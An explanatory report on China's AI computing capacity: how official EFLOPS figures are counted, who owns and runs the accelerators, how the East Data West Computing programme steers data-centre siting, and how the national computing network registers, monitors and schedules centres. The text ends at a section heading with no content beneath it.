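# China's national computing network and the state's share of Chinese AI compute

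## How Chinese AI compute is counted and who runs it

AI compute is the capacity of specialised chips, called accelerators, to train and run AI models. China has more of it than any country except the United States. The official count at the end of September 2026 was 2,592 EFLOPS, or about 2.6 billion trillion arithmetic operations per second, according to a government press conference reported by Xinhua (周 and 赵, 2026, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*). State-owned telecom companies hold part of that capacity, private internet companies hold another large part, and city governments, Huawei and many smaller firms also hold some. The central government has some influence over all of these owners, but more over some than others.

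How much of the stock the state directs depends on its power over the companies that run the chips as well as on the number of chips. If a ministry wanted a very large model trained quickly, the state could order a company it owns to switch a cluster to that job. To use the same number of chips at Alibaba, the government would have to buy time on them, bargain for them or seize them, and Alibaba could delay or ask for something in return.

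### Chips and the work they do

An accelerator is a chip that does the same simple arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once, which is most of what an AI model needs. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, and Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates industry and telecoms, sets the official categories of computing power. Its *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) separates general-purpose compute on ordinary processors, supercomputing, and "intelligent" compute on GPUs and other specialised chips. Intelligent computing capacity is therefore the official statistic closest to AI compute.

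Headlines sometimes quote the wider total for all computing power instead. In November 2026, the state broadcaster's report *算力总规模位居世界第二 我国推进具身智能等领域数据标准制定* (吴 and 刘, 2026) put China's total at the equivalent of 3,100 EFLOPS. Such totals include ordinary processors, so this figure does not belong in the same series as the September one.

Training a model and running it put different demands on chips. Training adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to fit a huge body of data, and it ties up thousands of closely linked chips for weeks. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), by MIIT's research academy 中国信息通信研究院 (CAICT), cites 25,000 Nvidia A100s over 100 days for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 16,000 H100s over 54 days for Meta's Llama 3. Running a finished model to answer users' requests is called inference. Each request is small, so the work can be spread across many modest sites, and memory and bandwidth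 matter more than raw arithmetic speed. CAICT estimates that training a large general model from scratch takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips, while a centre with the speed of about a hundred H100s can handle inference or the tuning of small models.

A national total doesn't show how much computing power is in large clusters and how much is spread across small centres. A hundred small centres can add up to the same EFLOPS as one big cluster and still be of little use for training a leading model. MIIT's separate count of large sites is therefore useful. In mid-2026, 52 facilities had more than 10,000 accelerators each, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots, and Next-Generation Communications* (2026).

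### EFLOPS, H100-equivalents, racks and megawatts

One EFLOPS is a billion billion (10^18) floating-point operations per second, where each operation is a single addition or multiplication of the kind AI models run on. Chinese officials also use PFLOPS, a thousandth as large, and count them in units of ten thousand (万). In *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS*, 高 and 向 (2026) report 245万 PFLOPS, or 2,450 EFLOPS, for the end of July 2026.

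The unit means little without the precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less exact. Nvidia's H100 peaks at about 67 trillion operations per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, about 990 trillion on its 16-bit circuits for AI, and twice that at 8 bits. Counting at 16 bits instead of 32 can therefore raise a data centre's reported capacity about fifteenfold with no added chips.

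China's official computing figures probably switched from 32-bit to 16-bit precision after the 2023 action plan. The plan aimed for 300 EFLOPS of total computing power by 2025, with 35% of it intelligent, or 105 EFLOPS. The official count of intelligent capacity at the end of 2025 was 1,590 EFLOPS. New construction explains some of the difference. The plan doesn't state a precision, but its rule of thumb for one EFLOPS (500,000 mainstream server processors, or five Tianhe-2A supercomputers) also appears in an earlier glossary from the Beijing city government, *名词解释*, which expresses compute at 32 bits. Current figures use 16 bits, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be combined to measure growth.

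Analysts often compare different chips by converting their capacity to H100-equivalents. They divide a system's peak speed by that of an H100 at the same precision, so one EFLOPS at 16 bits is roughly 1,000 H100s and the September 2026 total is roughly 2.6 million. Huawei's Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, which joins 384 Ascend chips, reaches 300 PFLOPS according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025). That is about 300 H100-equivalents. The conversion leaves out memory, software and the links between chips, which also affect performance. No cluster runs at its peak speed, and MIIT's China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (中国信息通信研究院) considers 40–50% of theoretical speed a good result in training.

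Standard racks and megawatts measure a data centre's power capacity rather than its chips. In Chinese statistics, a standard rack is 2.5 kilowatts of equipment power, regardless of the physical cabinet. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so it counts as four standard racks. Xinhua's *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (高, 2026) gives the government's count for the end of 2025 as more than 13.73 million standard racks, or about 34 gigawatts, but that includes ordinary servers as well as accelerators. Companies planning AI sites tend to use megawatts or gigawatts, and their figures can far exceed what the chips in operation draw, because they may include capacity that is only contracted. China Mobile has contracted for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centres, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

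MIIT put the rack utilisation rate at 71.4% in mid-2026. The Beijing glossary defines that rate as racks in use divided by total racks, so a rack full of idle accelerators can still count as in use. The rate therefore doesn't show what fraction of installed computing capacity is doing work, which is the kind of utilisation that matters for AI.

### The official series

MIIT officials now announce intelligent computing capacity about once a quarter. Vice-minister Xiong Jijun gave the mid-2025 figure at a conference in Datong, which 环球网's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) covered. His colleague Zhang Yunming gave the next two, which appear in Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026) and Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The 2030 target comes from MIIT's five-year plan for the information and communications industry, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划*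 (2026).

| End of | Intelligent computing capacity (EFLOPS) | Added since previous date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | – | 环球网 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 802 | Xinhua |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 292 | Xinhua Daily Telegraph |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 303 | CCTV News |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 407 | 周 and 赵 |
| 2030 (target) | 9,800 | 7,208 | *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* |

The numbers are at least consistent with one another. Other official sources label three of them as 16-bit: MIIT's academy for June 2025, the National Data Administration for December 2025, and Xinhua's Chinese service, 新华社 (2026), for June 2026. Xinhua also reports growth of 177% over the year to June 2026, which matches the rise from 788 to 2,185. The 2030 target has no label, but the plan's table starts from the same 1,590 for 2025, so the target is presumably a 16-bit figure too.

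Growth has been uneven. Officials put the September 2026 figure 146% above that of a year earlier. That implies China had about 1,050 EFLOPS in September 2025 and added around 540 in the last three months of that year, more than in any quarter since. Either many sites opened just before year-end or the count caught up with sites that were already open; it is impossible to tell which from the series alone. The 2030 target requires growth of only about 44% a year from 2025, well below recent rates. But in absolute terms, China would have to add around 420 EFLOPS every quarter from September 2026 onwards, slightly more than it added that summer.

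The National Institute of Data Development also counts compute. Its director, Hu Jianbo, gave a figure equal to 2,400 EFLOPS for June 2026 (Internet Info Agency, 2026). That is a tenth higher than MIIT's figure for the same date, although the growth rate he quoted implies the same December figure as MIIT's, 1,590 EFLOPS. Outsiders can check either count only indirectly.

### Who plans, owns and rents

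Four central bodies matter most. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the top economic planner, leads in deciding where large data centres should go. MIIT regulates the telecom industry, and its five-year plan calls for clusters of 10,000 and 100,000 chips, automatic monitoring of computing sites and a unified national market for computing services. The National Data Administration, which opened in 2023 under the NDRC, works on connecting and monitoring computing centres across the country. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) acts as the central government's shareholder in its large companies, including the telecom groups. SASAC co-signed the 2023 action plan, so the plan had the backing of the telecom groups' owner as well as their regulator.

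Local governments supply land, power connections and money, and many have built computing centres through companies they own. Some also pay part of the customer's bill through compute vouchers. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 50 million yuan a year for these vouchers, according to 廉 (2026).

The state carriers (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom) own the national telecom networks and have become major builders of AI data centres. China Mobile's site in Harbin alone has 6.93 EFLOPS of computing capacity. The hyperscalers, mainly Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, are private companies. They use accelerators for their own models and products and rent out capacity through their clouds.

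Huawei, a private company owned by its employees, designs chips and runs a cloud. Policy helps it find buyers because, according to the consultancy Sinolytics, state-backed centres must use domestic chips. Chinese designers shipped more than 820,000 accelerators in 2024, and their share of the home market rose to 30% from 15% a year earlier, according to figures from the market researcher IDC cited by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

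Start-ups that develop models, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, have far less hardware than the hyperscalers, so they rely more on renting. Independent data-centre operators such as GDS and VNET lease space, power and cooling to tenants who usually install their own chips.

A single cluster can involve several of these parties. Changan, a state-owned carmaker, built a 1.42-EFLOPS computing centre with Baidu, and the centre runs on Baidu's software platform. A count by owner could easily classify the centre differently from a count by operator.

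### Five forms of state direction

The state can direct compute in five ways, and each gives it a different decision:

- Siting settles where compute stands.
- Scheduling settles which jobs it runs.
- Ownership settles who holds it.
- Subsidy affects who can afford it.
- Influence, through regulators, the Communist Party and small shareholdings, affects what private owners do with it.

The state's share of Chinese AI compute depends on the test used for state direction, and different tests can give very different shares. ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, has invested in large AI data centres in Inner Mongolia, one of eight regions the government designated as hubs for data-centre construction. A ByteDance cluster in that hub would count towards the state's share if the test were location, but not if it were ownership. Its location would not show whether it accepts jobs from a public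 platform, whether any of its customers pay with vouchers, or how much Beijing can get ByteDance to do.

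## How East Data West Computing steers where data centres are built

East Data West Computing (东数西算) is the central government's programme for moving data-centre construction towards regions with spare land and electricity. It is the state's main tool for steering where data centres are built, and it applies to both private and state-owned ones. In 2024 a local land committee approved ByteDance's plans for a data centre in Horinger New Area, near Hohhot, one of the zones the programme sets aside for large sites. The first phase has 100 megawatts of rack power (China Daily, *Volcano Engine Computing Power Center launches in Hohhot*, 2024), enough for about 80,000 H100s. Although the state chose the zone, ByteDance still decides which chips to use, which computing jobs to run and which customers to serve.

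### From local projects to a national plan

Companies began building data centres inland before the programme started. China Telecom started building near Hohhot in 2011. From about 2013, officials in Guizhou, a poor south-western province with cool weather and plenty of hydropower, courted cloud companies with tax breaks. Tencent, Huawei, Apple and all three state carriers built there (Stokols, 2025, *Energy and AI Coordination in the 'Eastern Data Western Computing' Plan*). Alibaba opened a large site in the hills north-west of Beijing in 2016.

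In May 2021 the NDRC and three other agencies turned these local efforts into a national scheme with their *算力枢纽实施方案* (2021), the hub plan. The government approved the four hubs in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia late that year and the other four in February 2022, according to the news site Sixth Tone. Construction officially began that month. An NDRC official explained at the time that the east was running short of land and energy for large data centres, according to Yicai Global's *China Gives Go-Ahead for Eight Computing Hubs, Mainly in Country’s West*.

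The wording of the siting rules has since become stricter. In a 2024 interview about the programme, a National Data Administration official called them a "rigid constraint" (刚性约束), a phrase from a plan that five agencies had issued in December 2023. The five-year plan for 2026–2030 continues the programme, whose emphasis is shifting. According to *Inner Mongolia flexing green computing, AI biz strengths* (Li and Yuan, 2026), the administration's deputy head, Xia Bing, said in August 2026 that the new stage was about the efficiency of the whole system rather than just more capacity.

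### Eight hubs and ten clusters

A hub is a region, sometimes covering several provinces, and a cluster is a much smaller zone inside it where large data centres are meant to be built. The 2021 plan allowed up to two clusters in a hub that crosses provincial borders and one in each single-province hub. The technology site BestHub lists the ten resulting clusters.

| Hub | Clusters | Location |
|---|---|---|
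| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | North-west of Beijing |
| Yangtze River Delta | Delta demonstration zone; Wuhu | Around Shanghai's western edge; Anhui province |
| Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | North of Guangzhou |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu; Chongqing | Chengdu; Chongqing |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Near Hohhot, with a second site in Ulanqab |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Near Guiyang |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Eastern Gansu |
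| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Western Ningxia |

The siting rules for large data centres apply to clusters, but the government's statistics on the programme's success usually cover hubs. A server hall in central Shanghai is in a hub but not in a cluster, so it counts towards the hub total even though the programme did not change its location.

### Cheap power and the cost of distance

Electricity is the west's biggest advantage. Data centres in Hohhot pay about 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour (杨, 贾 and 熊, 2026, *呼和浩特：绿电筑云 算力向新*). The price in Qingyang is 0.398 yuan, which is 0.2 to 0.3 yuan lower than in the east, according to China Electronics News (2026). Inner Mongolia and Gansu have far more wind and solar energy than local users need. The cool climate also helps. Hohhot averages 7°C over the year, so outside air can do much of the cooling for more than 200 days.

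A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 12.5 megawatts before cooling, or roughly 110 million kilowatt-hours a year. At a price gap of 0.2 to 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour, moving it west would save an AI company 22 to 33 million yuan a year. 杨, 贾 and 熊 put the saving at about 50 million yuan for a cluster of that size in Hohhot, which would require a wider price gap or a cluster that uses more power. China Electronics News also says that electricity makes up 60% of data-centre spending. That figure presumably excludes the chips, which cost far more than the power to run them.

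Distance limits which computing jobs can move. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and network equipment adds further delay. Zhongwei is more than 1,200 kilometres from Beijing, so a signal takes at least 6 milliseconds each way. The 2021 plan set a one-way limit of 20 milliseconds for data centres in clusters and 10 milliseconds for those inside cities. Hohhot is within 5 milliseconds of the Beijing region and within 20 of Shanghai and Guangdong.

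In the 2024 interview, the data administration's official said that share trading and self-driving cars need computers close by, but AI training and inference, video rendering and backup can all go west. A person who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer won't notice another 20 milliseconds. In 2021, however, planners had grouped AI inference with video calls and remote medicine as work that needs constant, fast data exchange. They expected the four western provinces to take background processing, offline analysis and backup, and their plan didn't mention AI training. So the government chose these hubs mainly for storage and routine processing, before the boom in large AI models.

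### How the government steers a project

The Chinese government's main siting rule, from late 2021, is that new large data centres should "in principle" be built in the hub clusters (*贯彻落实碳达峰碳中和目标要求推动数据中心和5G等新型基础设施绿色高质量发展实施方案*). Inner Mongolia and Gansu both define "large" as 3,000 standard racks or more. That is 7.5 megawatts, enough to run about 6,000 H100s, so almost any data centre that could train a leading model counts as large.

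"In principle" allows exceptions. Inner Mongolia's 2024 policy on the Horinger cluster relies on "window guidance", a Chinese term for informal official instructions. The policy doesn't ban developers from building large centres elsewhere in the region, but those who do lose access to its support.

Land and tax policy also steers data centres towards the hubs. Under the 2021 rules, local governments are not to offer cheap land or tax breaks to new data centres outside the hubs. Gansu's 2022 measures go further and rule out both everywhere in the province except the Qingyang cluster. 杨 and 何 (2022) reported in *“东数西算”算力向西火热挺进* that Qingyang had set aside more than 17,000 mu (about 11 square kilometres) for a computing park.

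Energy quotas have a stronger effect, especially in the east. A large data centre needs an energy allotment from the authorities, and the central government promises to help projects inside the clusters get one. In a 2021 notice, Shanghai named the new data centres whose energy use it would support. Many of them have exactly 3,000 racks and 18 megawatts, which looks like a ceiling per project. ByteDance's first phase in Horinger is more than five times that size.

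Provinces can also make power cheaper. Inner Mongolia promises data centres stable low prices and at least 80% green electricity. An AI computing centre that costs 10 billion yuan or more and exceeds 10 EFLOPS can also be allotted new wind or solar capacity. Some discounts steer the choice of chip as well as the location. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia cut electricity bills by up to half for large sites that use Chinese chips.

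The last two controls limit wasted electricity and unused racks. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.25, a centre whose servers draw 100 megawatts uses another 25 for cooling, power conversion and lighting. The programme originally required hub data centres to have a PUE of no more than 1.20 to 1.25 and a rack utilisation rate of at least 65%, according to BestHub. Inner Mongolia now requires new centres to keep their PUE to 1.2 or below. The largest facilities across China, including older buildings, averaged 1.34 at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026).

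The rule on rack use is meant to stop speculative building. The 2021 rules withhold support for new clusters and large centres in areas where less than half of the rack space is in use after a year of operation. Data centres in western China then used about 30% of their capacity, and the government wanted to raise that to more than 50% by 2025.

### Where the new capacity went

Chinese officials often say that the hubs account for 60% of new computing power, a figure that began as a target. The December 2023 plan called for the hubs to supply more than 60% of the country's new computing power by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023). The government's 2024 action plan for greener data centres repeated the target and makes clear that it covers all types of computing and whole hub regions. In August 2025 Liu Liehong, the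 head of the data administration, announced that the hubs had passed 60% (China Daily, 2025).

The hubs' share is higher for AI compute alone. Liu put their intelligent computing capacity at 620 EFLOPS out of a national 780, or 79%. By the end of July 2026, they had more than 80% of the national total of 2,450 EFLOPS, according to Li and Yuan. The hubs therefore supplied about four-fifths of the growth between the two counts.

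Most of that is probably not in the remote west. Inner Mongolia had 326 EFLOPS of AI compute in mid-2026. Guizhou was aiming for 190 EFLOPS of all computing power by the end of the year (China Daily, 2026), and Qingyang for 150 (Hu and Ma, 2026, *Gansu to speed up data cluster projects*). Even if both had reached those targets by July, the three together would have had only 27% of the national total. More than half of China's AI compute would then be in the other hubs, which include the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. This calculation is rough because the local figures have no stated precision, but the gap is too large to be a rounding error.

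A data centre's location in a hub is therefore weak evidence that the state directed where it was built. About 80% of Chinese AI compute is in the hubs, including server halls that companies would have built near their big-city customers anyway. A count limited to the ten clusters would better show what the programme changed, but the government's headline figures don't include one.

Investment has fallen short of the early forecasts. At the launch, a state television report predicted more than 400 billion yuan a year for five years. Stokols found publicly disclosed projects worth about 240 billion yuan in total by the end of 2024. The government itself had invested 44 billion by August 2024. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* points out that announcements also outpace construction. In August 2026 Hohhot and Ulanqab signed projects with a planned value of 136 billion yuan at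 a single conference, but that figure should not be counted as money spent.

It is harder to tell what the western centres are used for. Tao writes that many of them still handle general computing and storage rather than advanced AI. Yet 146 of Hohhot's 150 EFLOPS are AI compute, and the share in Guizhou is above 90%. These claims can both be true because ordinary servers add very little to an EFLOPS total, and storage adds nothing. By the official rule of thumb of 500,000 server processors per EFLOPS, Hohhot's remaining 4 EFLOPS could be as many as two million processors. A western city can therefore use most of its data centre buildings for backups and bank records and still report that nearly all its computing power is for AI.

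### Who owns the centres in Inner Mongolia

Inner Mongolia illustrates the difference between siting and ownership, because state and private owners have both built there on a large scale. Its cluster has two main sites, Horinger and a park in Ulanqab, a city between Hohhot and Beijing. Hohhot has 62 computing centres, and Ulanqab had 56 in early 2025, according to China Daily (2025). The table lists the main known owners in the two cities.

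| Owner | Type | City | Known size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | State carrier | Hohhot | 6.7 EFLOPS in one centre (2025) | China Daily |
| China Telecom | State carrier | Hohhot | – | Stokols |
| China Unicom | State carrier | Hohhot | – | 杨, 贾 and 熊 |
| Banks and other financial institutions | Mostly state-owned | Hohhot | 16 institutions | 杨, 贾 and 熊 |
| China Meteorological Administration | Central government | Hohhot | – | China Daily |
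| China Datang | State power company | Ulanqab | 6 EFLOPS planned | China Daily |
| ByteDance | Private | Hohhot | 100 MW in first phase | China Daily |
| Alibaba | Private | Ulanqab | – | China Daily |
| Kuaishou (short video) | Private | Both | – | 杨, 贾 and 熊; China Daily |
| Huawei | Private, employee-owned | Both | – | Sinocities |
| UCloud | Private cloud company | Ulanqab | – | China Daily |
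| Apple | Foreign | Ulanqab | – | Sinocities |

Some of these are whole campuses, and the bank sites may hold few accelerators, so counting the names on each side is a poor way to judge who has more AI compute. Hohhot has about 45% of the region's AI compute. Much of the rest is probably in Ulanqab, where private companies are more prominent. Alibaba's presence there is well documented, and one of its buildings is on the Chinese government's 2023 list of green data centres, *2023年度国家绿色数据中心名单*. Private companies may well hold a large part of Inner Mongolia's AI compute, perhaps most of it, but there is no public breakdown by owner.

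Even a full list of building owners wouldn't show who controls the chips. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity and rents nearly all of it, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). In Hohhot, China Mobile and ByteDance's Volcano Engine jointly offer a confidential AI service on a cluster of 10,000 Chinese chips, so a state carrier and a private company both have a say over what that cluster does.

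### Policy or cheap power?

The programme may have caused the move west, or companies that needed a lot of electricity may have gone where it was cheap. The Berlin think tank MERICS took the first view in *Oceans of data lift all boats*, arguing that the plan "defies market logic" because companies want their data close to their customers. Zhongwei's data centres were two-thirds idle in 2021. MERICS's argument was stronger when most of the work was websites and business software, because training AI models requires electricity far more than it requires nearby users. Pilz and Heim (2023) found in *Compute at Scale* that American and European companies were also moving large data centres to remote places for land and power. Everlyn and colleagues credit both the policy and AI demand for the move inland.

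The best evidence for the market explanation comes from Datong, a city in Shanxi province close to both Zhangjiakou and Ulanqab. It has a similar climate and is also near Beijing, but Shanxi isn't in any of the eight hubs. Chindata, a data-centre company that gets most of its revenue from ByteDance, has built a huge site there, and Volcano Engine is building another. The Datong Ecology and Environment Bureau's *关于火山云太行算力中心项目二期工程220kV输变电工程环境影响报告表的批复* (2025) covers a substation for the second phase of Volcano Engine's site. The substation can supply roughly 300 megawatts, about three times the rack power of ByteDance's first phase in Horinger. The document came well after officials had begun to call the siting rules a rigid constraint. The rules evidently didn't stop a large private company from building outside the hubs, and a hub label wasn't necessary to attract one.

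Hub governments also look to sites outside the hubs. In its 2026 computing plan, Chongqing encourages companies to build clusters of more than 10,000 chips in Xinjiang, which is not a hub, and supply Chongqing with computing power from there.

Qingyang's growth, by contrast, seems to owe a lot to the programme. It is a remote city that had no established cloud industry when the government picked it, and its first big projects in 2022 came from China Mobile and China Telecom. By the end of 2025 it had more than 100 EFLOPS of AI compute, about 6% of the national total. Private companies, including Kingsoft Cloud, have come too. An executive told Stokols that his firm had a subsidiary there, which was probably training AI models on restricted Nvidia chips. But it is hard to see why so much compute would have gone to Qingyang, rather than to another windy city with cheap power, without the hub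 designation and the early spending by state companies. Zhongwei has grown more slowly, and most of the data centres announced there belong to the state carriers.

The two explanations also overlap, because cheap power is partly a result of policy. Provincial governments approve the wind farms, arrange direct supply to data centres and in some cases pay part of the electricity bill. Still, the programme's effect seems to have been largest in Gansu and Ningxia, where private companies had shown little interest. It probably sped up building in Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, which had already attracted data centres. Private companies have built on both sides of the hub's border around Beijing, so the designation may have made little difference there.

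## How the national computing network monitors and schedules compute

East Data West Computing affects where companies build data centres, but the owners still decide which jobs run in them. The national computing network (全国一体化算力网) could also give the state some influence over which jobs run. It is a project to connect, monitor and schedule computing centres across China as one system. Officials compare it to the power grid, with customers drawing computing power from whichever centre has spare capacity.

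In Chinese policy documents, "scheduling" (调度) can mean anything from listing spare capacity on a website to ordering a centre to run a particular job. Those are very different amounts of control, so it helps to separate four steps:

- Registration: the owner tells the government where a centre is and how big it is.
- Monitoring: the owner keeps reporting which chips are busy and who is using them.
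- Offering: the owner lets outside users book capacity through a shared platform.
- Assignment: an authority can put a job on the chips whether or not the owner agrees.

As of December 2026, all but the smallest centres must register, whoever owns them. At least some of these centres are monitored. Offering capacity is voluntary, and the government's main plan for connecting the centres doesn't let any authority assign jobs to a private company's chips.

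### Registration and monitoring

In January 2025 Shanghai's economy and IT commission gave data-centre companies one week to enter every site of more than 100 standard racks in a national online register (上海市经济信息化委, 2025). The request was part of an MIIT census, so other provinces presumably did the same. The threshold is low, since 100 standard racks is 250 kilowatts, enough for about 200 H100s. Private owners are not exempt. The notice doesn't mention a penalty, but a large company would have little to gain from ignoring its own regulator.

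Monitoring of compute is incomplete, although MIIT announced at a conference in Langfang in September 2026 that it had achieved integrated monitoring nationwide. The first ten provincial platforms had joined the national one in August 2025 (Zhu, 2025, *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*). In its report on the Langfang announcement, the state broadcaster CCTV said that work to connect all 31 provincial platforms was still under way. In late November, MIIT, the cyberspace regulator and the NDRC issued a plan for the telecom network, *新一代通信网建设实施方案* (2026), which lists a unified national platform for monitoring and scheduling compute among the things to build. The likeliest explanation is that the ministry has a national register but receives live data from only some of the centres in it.

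A technical manual from Xiamen, a city in the south-east, shows what such live data can contain. Under *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025), computing centres that connect to the city's platform report the brand, model and speed of every accelerator. They also report each customer's name, how much compute it used, split between Nvidia and Chinese chips, and how busy its GPUs were in each hour of the day. Contracts go through a separate interface, with codes for the type of application. An official could therefore see how heavily a particular company was using its rented chips at three in the morning, though the daily reports don't include the job itself.

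In the manual, the "GPU usage rate" for a whole centre is the share of its capacity that customers have rented. A centre that has leased out half its chips reports 50%, even if the tenants have left them idle. Only the hourly customer readings measure how much the chips are actually working.

The network could collect the "billions" of monitoring records that CCTV mentions without having wide coverage. In Xiamen, each hourly reading has six values, including ones for the GPUs, memory and network. A centre that sent a reading every hour for each of 100 customers would produce 14,400 values a day, so about 200 such centres would produce a billion in a year.

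The monitoring probably covers only some of the hyperscalers' chips. Their buildings should be in the register, because inclusion depends on size. MIIT's main plan for connecting computing centres, *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025), aimed to link the "public" computing resources of the leading companies by 2026. The plan doesn't define "public", but it groups cloud companies with the carriers as suppliers, so the word seems to mean open to outside customers rather than state-owned. If so, the plan would cover capacity that Alibaba or Tencent rents out through its cloud, but not a cluster that ByteDance uses only for its own models.

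Xiamen's manual fits that reading. It lists "public" as the only accepted type of chip pool, and its sample data includes an invented "Baidu resource pool", which suggests that the programmers expected private cloud companies to connect. It is unclear whether any hyperscaler also reports the load on its in-house clusters. If none does, the government can't use this network to see how busy some of the country's most important AI chips are.

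### Offering capacity and assigning jobs

The national platform includes a marketplace, which officials call a computing supermarket. By September 2026 it had more than 10,000 registered business users and more than 200 suppliers offering over 2,000 computing products, according to CCTV. A product could be one server or a whole cluster, so these numbers don't show what share of China's AI compute is on offer.

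The national supercomputing internet, a separate network that also links AI centres, does publish a chip count. It connects more than 30 centres with about 200,000 GPU cards, according to CCTV's finance channel (2026). Even if every card were as fast as an H100, they would provide only about 9% of the official national compute total for June 2026. The largest site, in Zhengzhou, opened in April and has more than 60,000 Chinese accelerators. The channel also reported that shared queues had raised the network's utilisation from less than 50% to full load. Clusters rarely stay full, because chips fail or sit idle between jobs, but the claim suggests strong demand.

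That demand gives private companies a reason not to share their chips. In an interview with the *China Securities Journal* (2026), Tencent's cloud chief, Tang Daosheng, said the company had never had quite enough computing power. Its capital spending rose only 3% in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, mainly because it couldn't buy enough GPUs. Tang said that matching jobs to chips across a network was a very complex problem and that the answer was for companies to make good use of the computing power they already have. Fang Lei, an executive at a smaller computing supplier, told the newspaper that customers should combine capacity from different suppliers themselves, since they care most about cost. He saw the state's role as providing the infrastructure for that market.

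Government policy mostly matches Fang's view. MIIT's 2025 plan describes the approach as led by the market and promoted by the government, and calls for common rules on how suppliers join and leave. It "encourages" and "guides" private cloud companies. Its emergency provisions concern keeping the network running and don't include taking over private chips.

The state can still assign jobs in other ways. It can give orders to companies it owns, and under the 2010 National Defence Mobilisation Law it can requisition civilian property once a mobilisation has begun. The network would make both powers easier to use, because officials who know where the idle chips are and can reach them through a standard interface could carry out an order much faster than officials who have to phone each data centre.

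*Intelligence-Endogenous Management Platform for Computing and Network Convergence* (Hong, Qiu et al., 2023), an early Chinese design for such a network, proposed a group of master servers run by the government or a business alliance. These servers would collect information from the connected centres and send scheduling decisions back to them. The design is meant to leave suppliers in control of their own resources, but the same software could enforce orders if the law required suppliers to accept them.

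### Codes, platforms and optical links

The network adds common standards to the existing internet, as Liang and Cui (2025) explain in *Plan to Promote Computing Power Connectivity*. The most basic standard gives each pool of chips a code for its owner, industry, location, type and specification, so that different platforms can identify it in the same way. According to MIIT's explanation of the plan (2025), the aim is computing power that outsiders can query, communicate with and call on.

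Scheduling platforms use these codes to find capacity. One national service platform issues the codes and publishes market information. Regional and industry platforms search for suitable chips, check whether they are free and work out a network route to them. According to an item on the investment site Webull, this structure had passed a first verification by December 2025. By mid-2026 the authorities had approved 17 regional interconnection nodes, where the platforms and their network connections meet, though some may not be running yet.

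Fast optical links then carry the data. More than 70 transmission channels connected the hubs with other important regions by June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). The November plan calls for links of 400 and 800 gigabits per second (Gbps) between the hubs and the regions with the most demand, and for trials at 1,600 Gbps, Securities Times (2026) reported. The ministries also want to extend remote direct memory access from single buildings to long distances. This technique lets one computer read another's memory without involving its processor.

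China does not yet have a single system. In January 2026 CAICT's *算力互联网体系架构研究报告* described separate networks, some built around an industry and others around a region. Users still had trouble finding computing power, moving work to it and using it well. MIIT aims to connect public computing resources nationwide by 2028.

### One job from Shanghai to Qingyang

Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to adapt an open model to its own work. The model has 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the company has 10 terabytes of video to train it on, and the cheapest suitable chips are in Qingyang.

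The company first tells a platform what it needs. On the supercomputing internet, it can do this in ordinary language, and software breaks the request into tasks and looks for matching chips. For a training job like this one, price matters more than distance. The platform finds 64 free accelerators, checks that they can run the company's software and shows a price. Once the company accepts, the job waits in a queue, perhaps until the evening, when the centre is less busy.

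The video then has to be sent to Qingyang, which takes a little over two hours at 10 Gbps and most of a day at 1 Gbps. The cost of a fast dedicated line has been an obstacle for smaller customers, but the yearly rent, which once could reach a million yuan or more, has dropped to 200,000–300,000, according to the *China Securities Journal*.

In Qingyang, the centre's own software starts the job and records how long the chips run. The platform uses these records for monitoring, and the centre uses them for billing. The finished model is about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so it returns to Shanghai in about 11 seconds at the faster speed. The centre's owner agreed to this arrangement when it listed the chips on the platform.

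Some customers have little use for a distant computing centre. GEOVIS Raywin Technology built a satellite receiving station beside one in Lichuan, a mountain city in Hubei. One of its managers said that being so close made the work cheaper and more efficient (quoted in Xiong, 2026, *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities*).

### The six networks and the 2 trillion yuan draft

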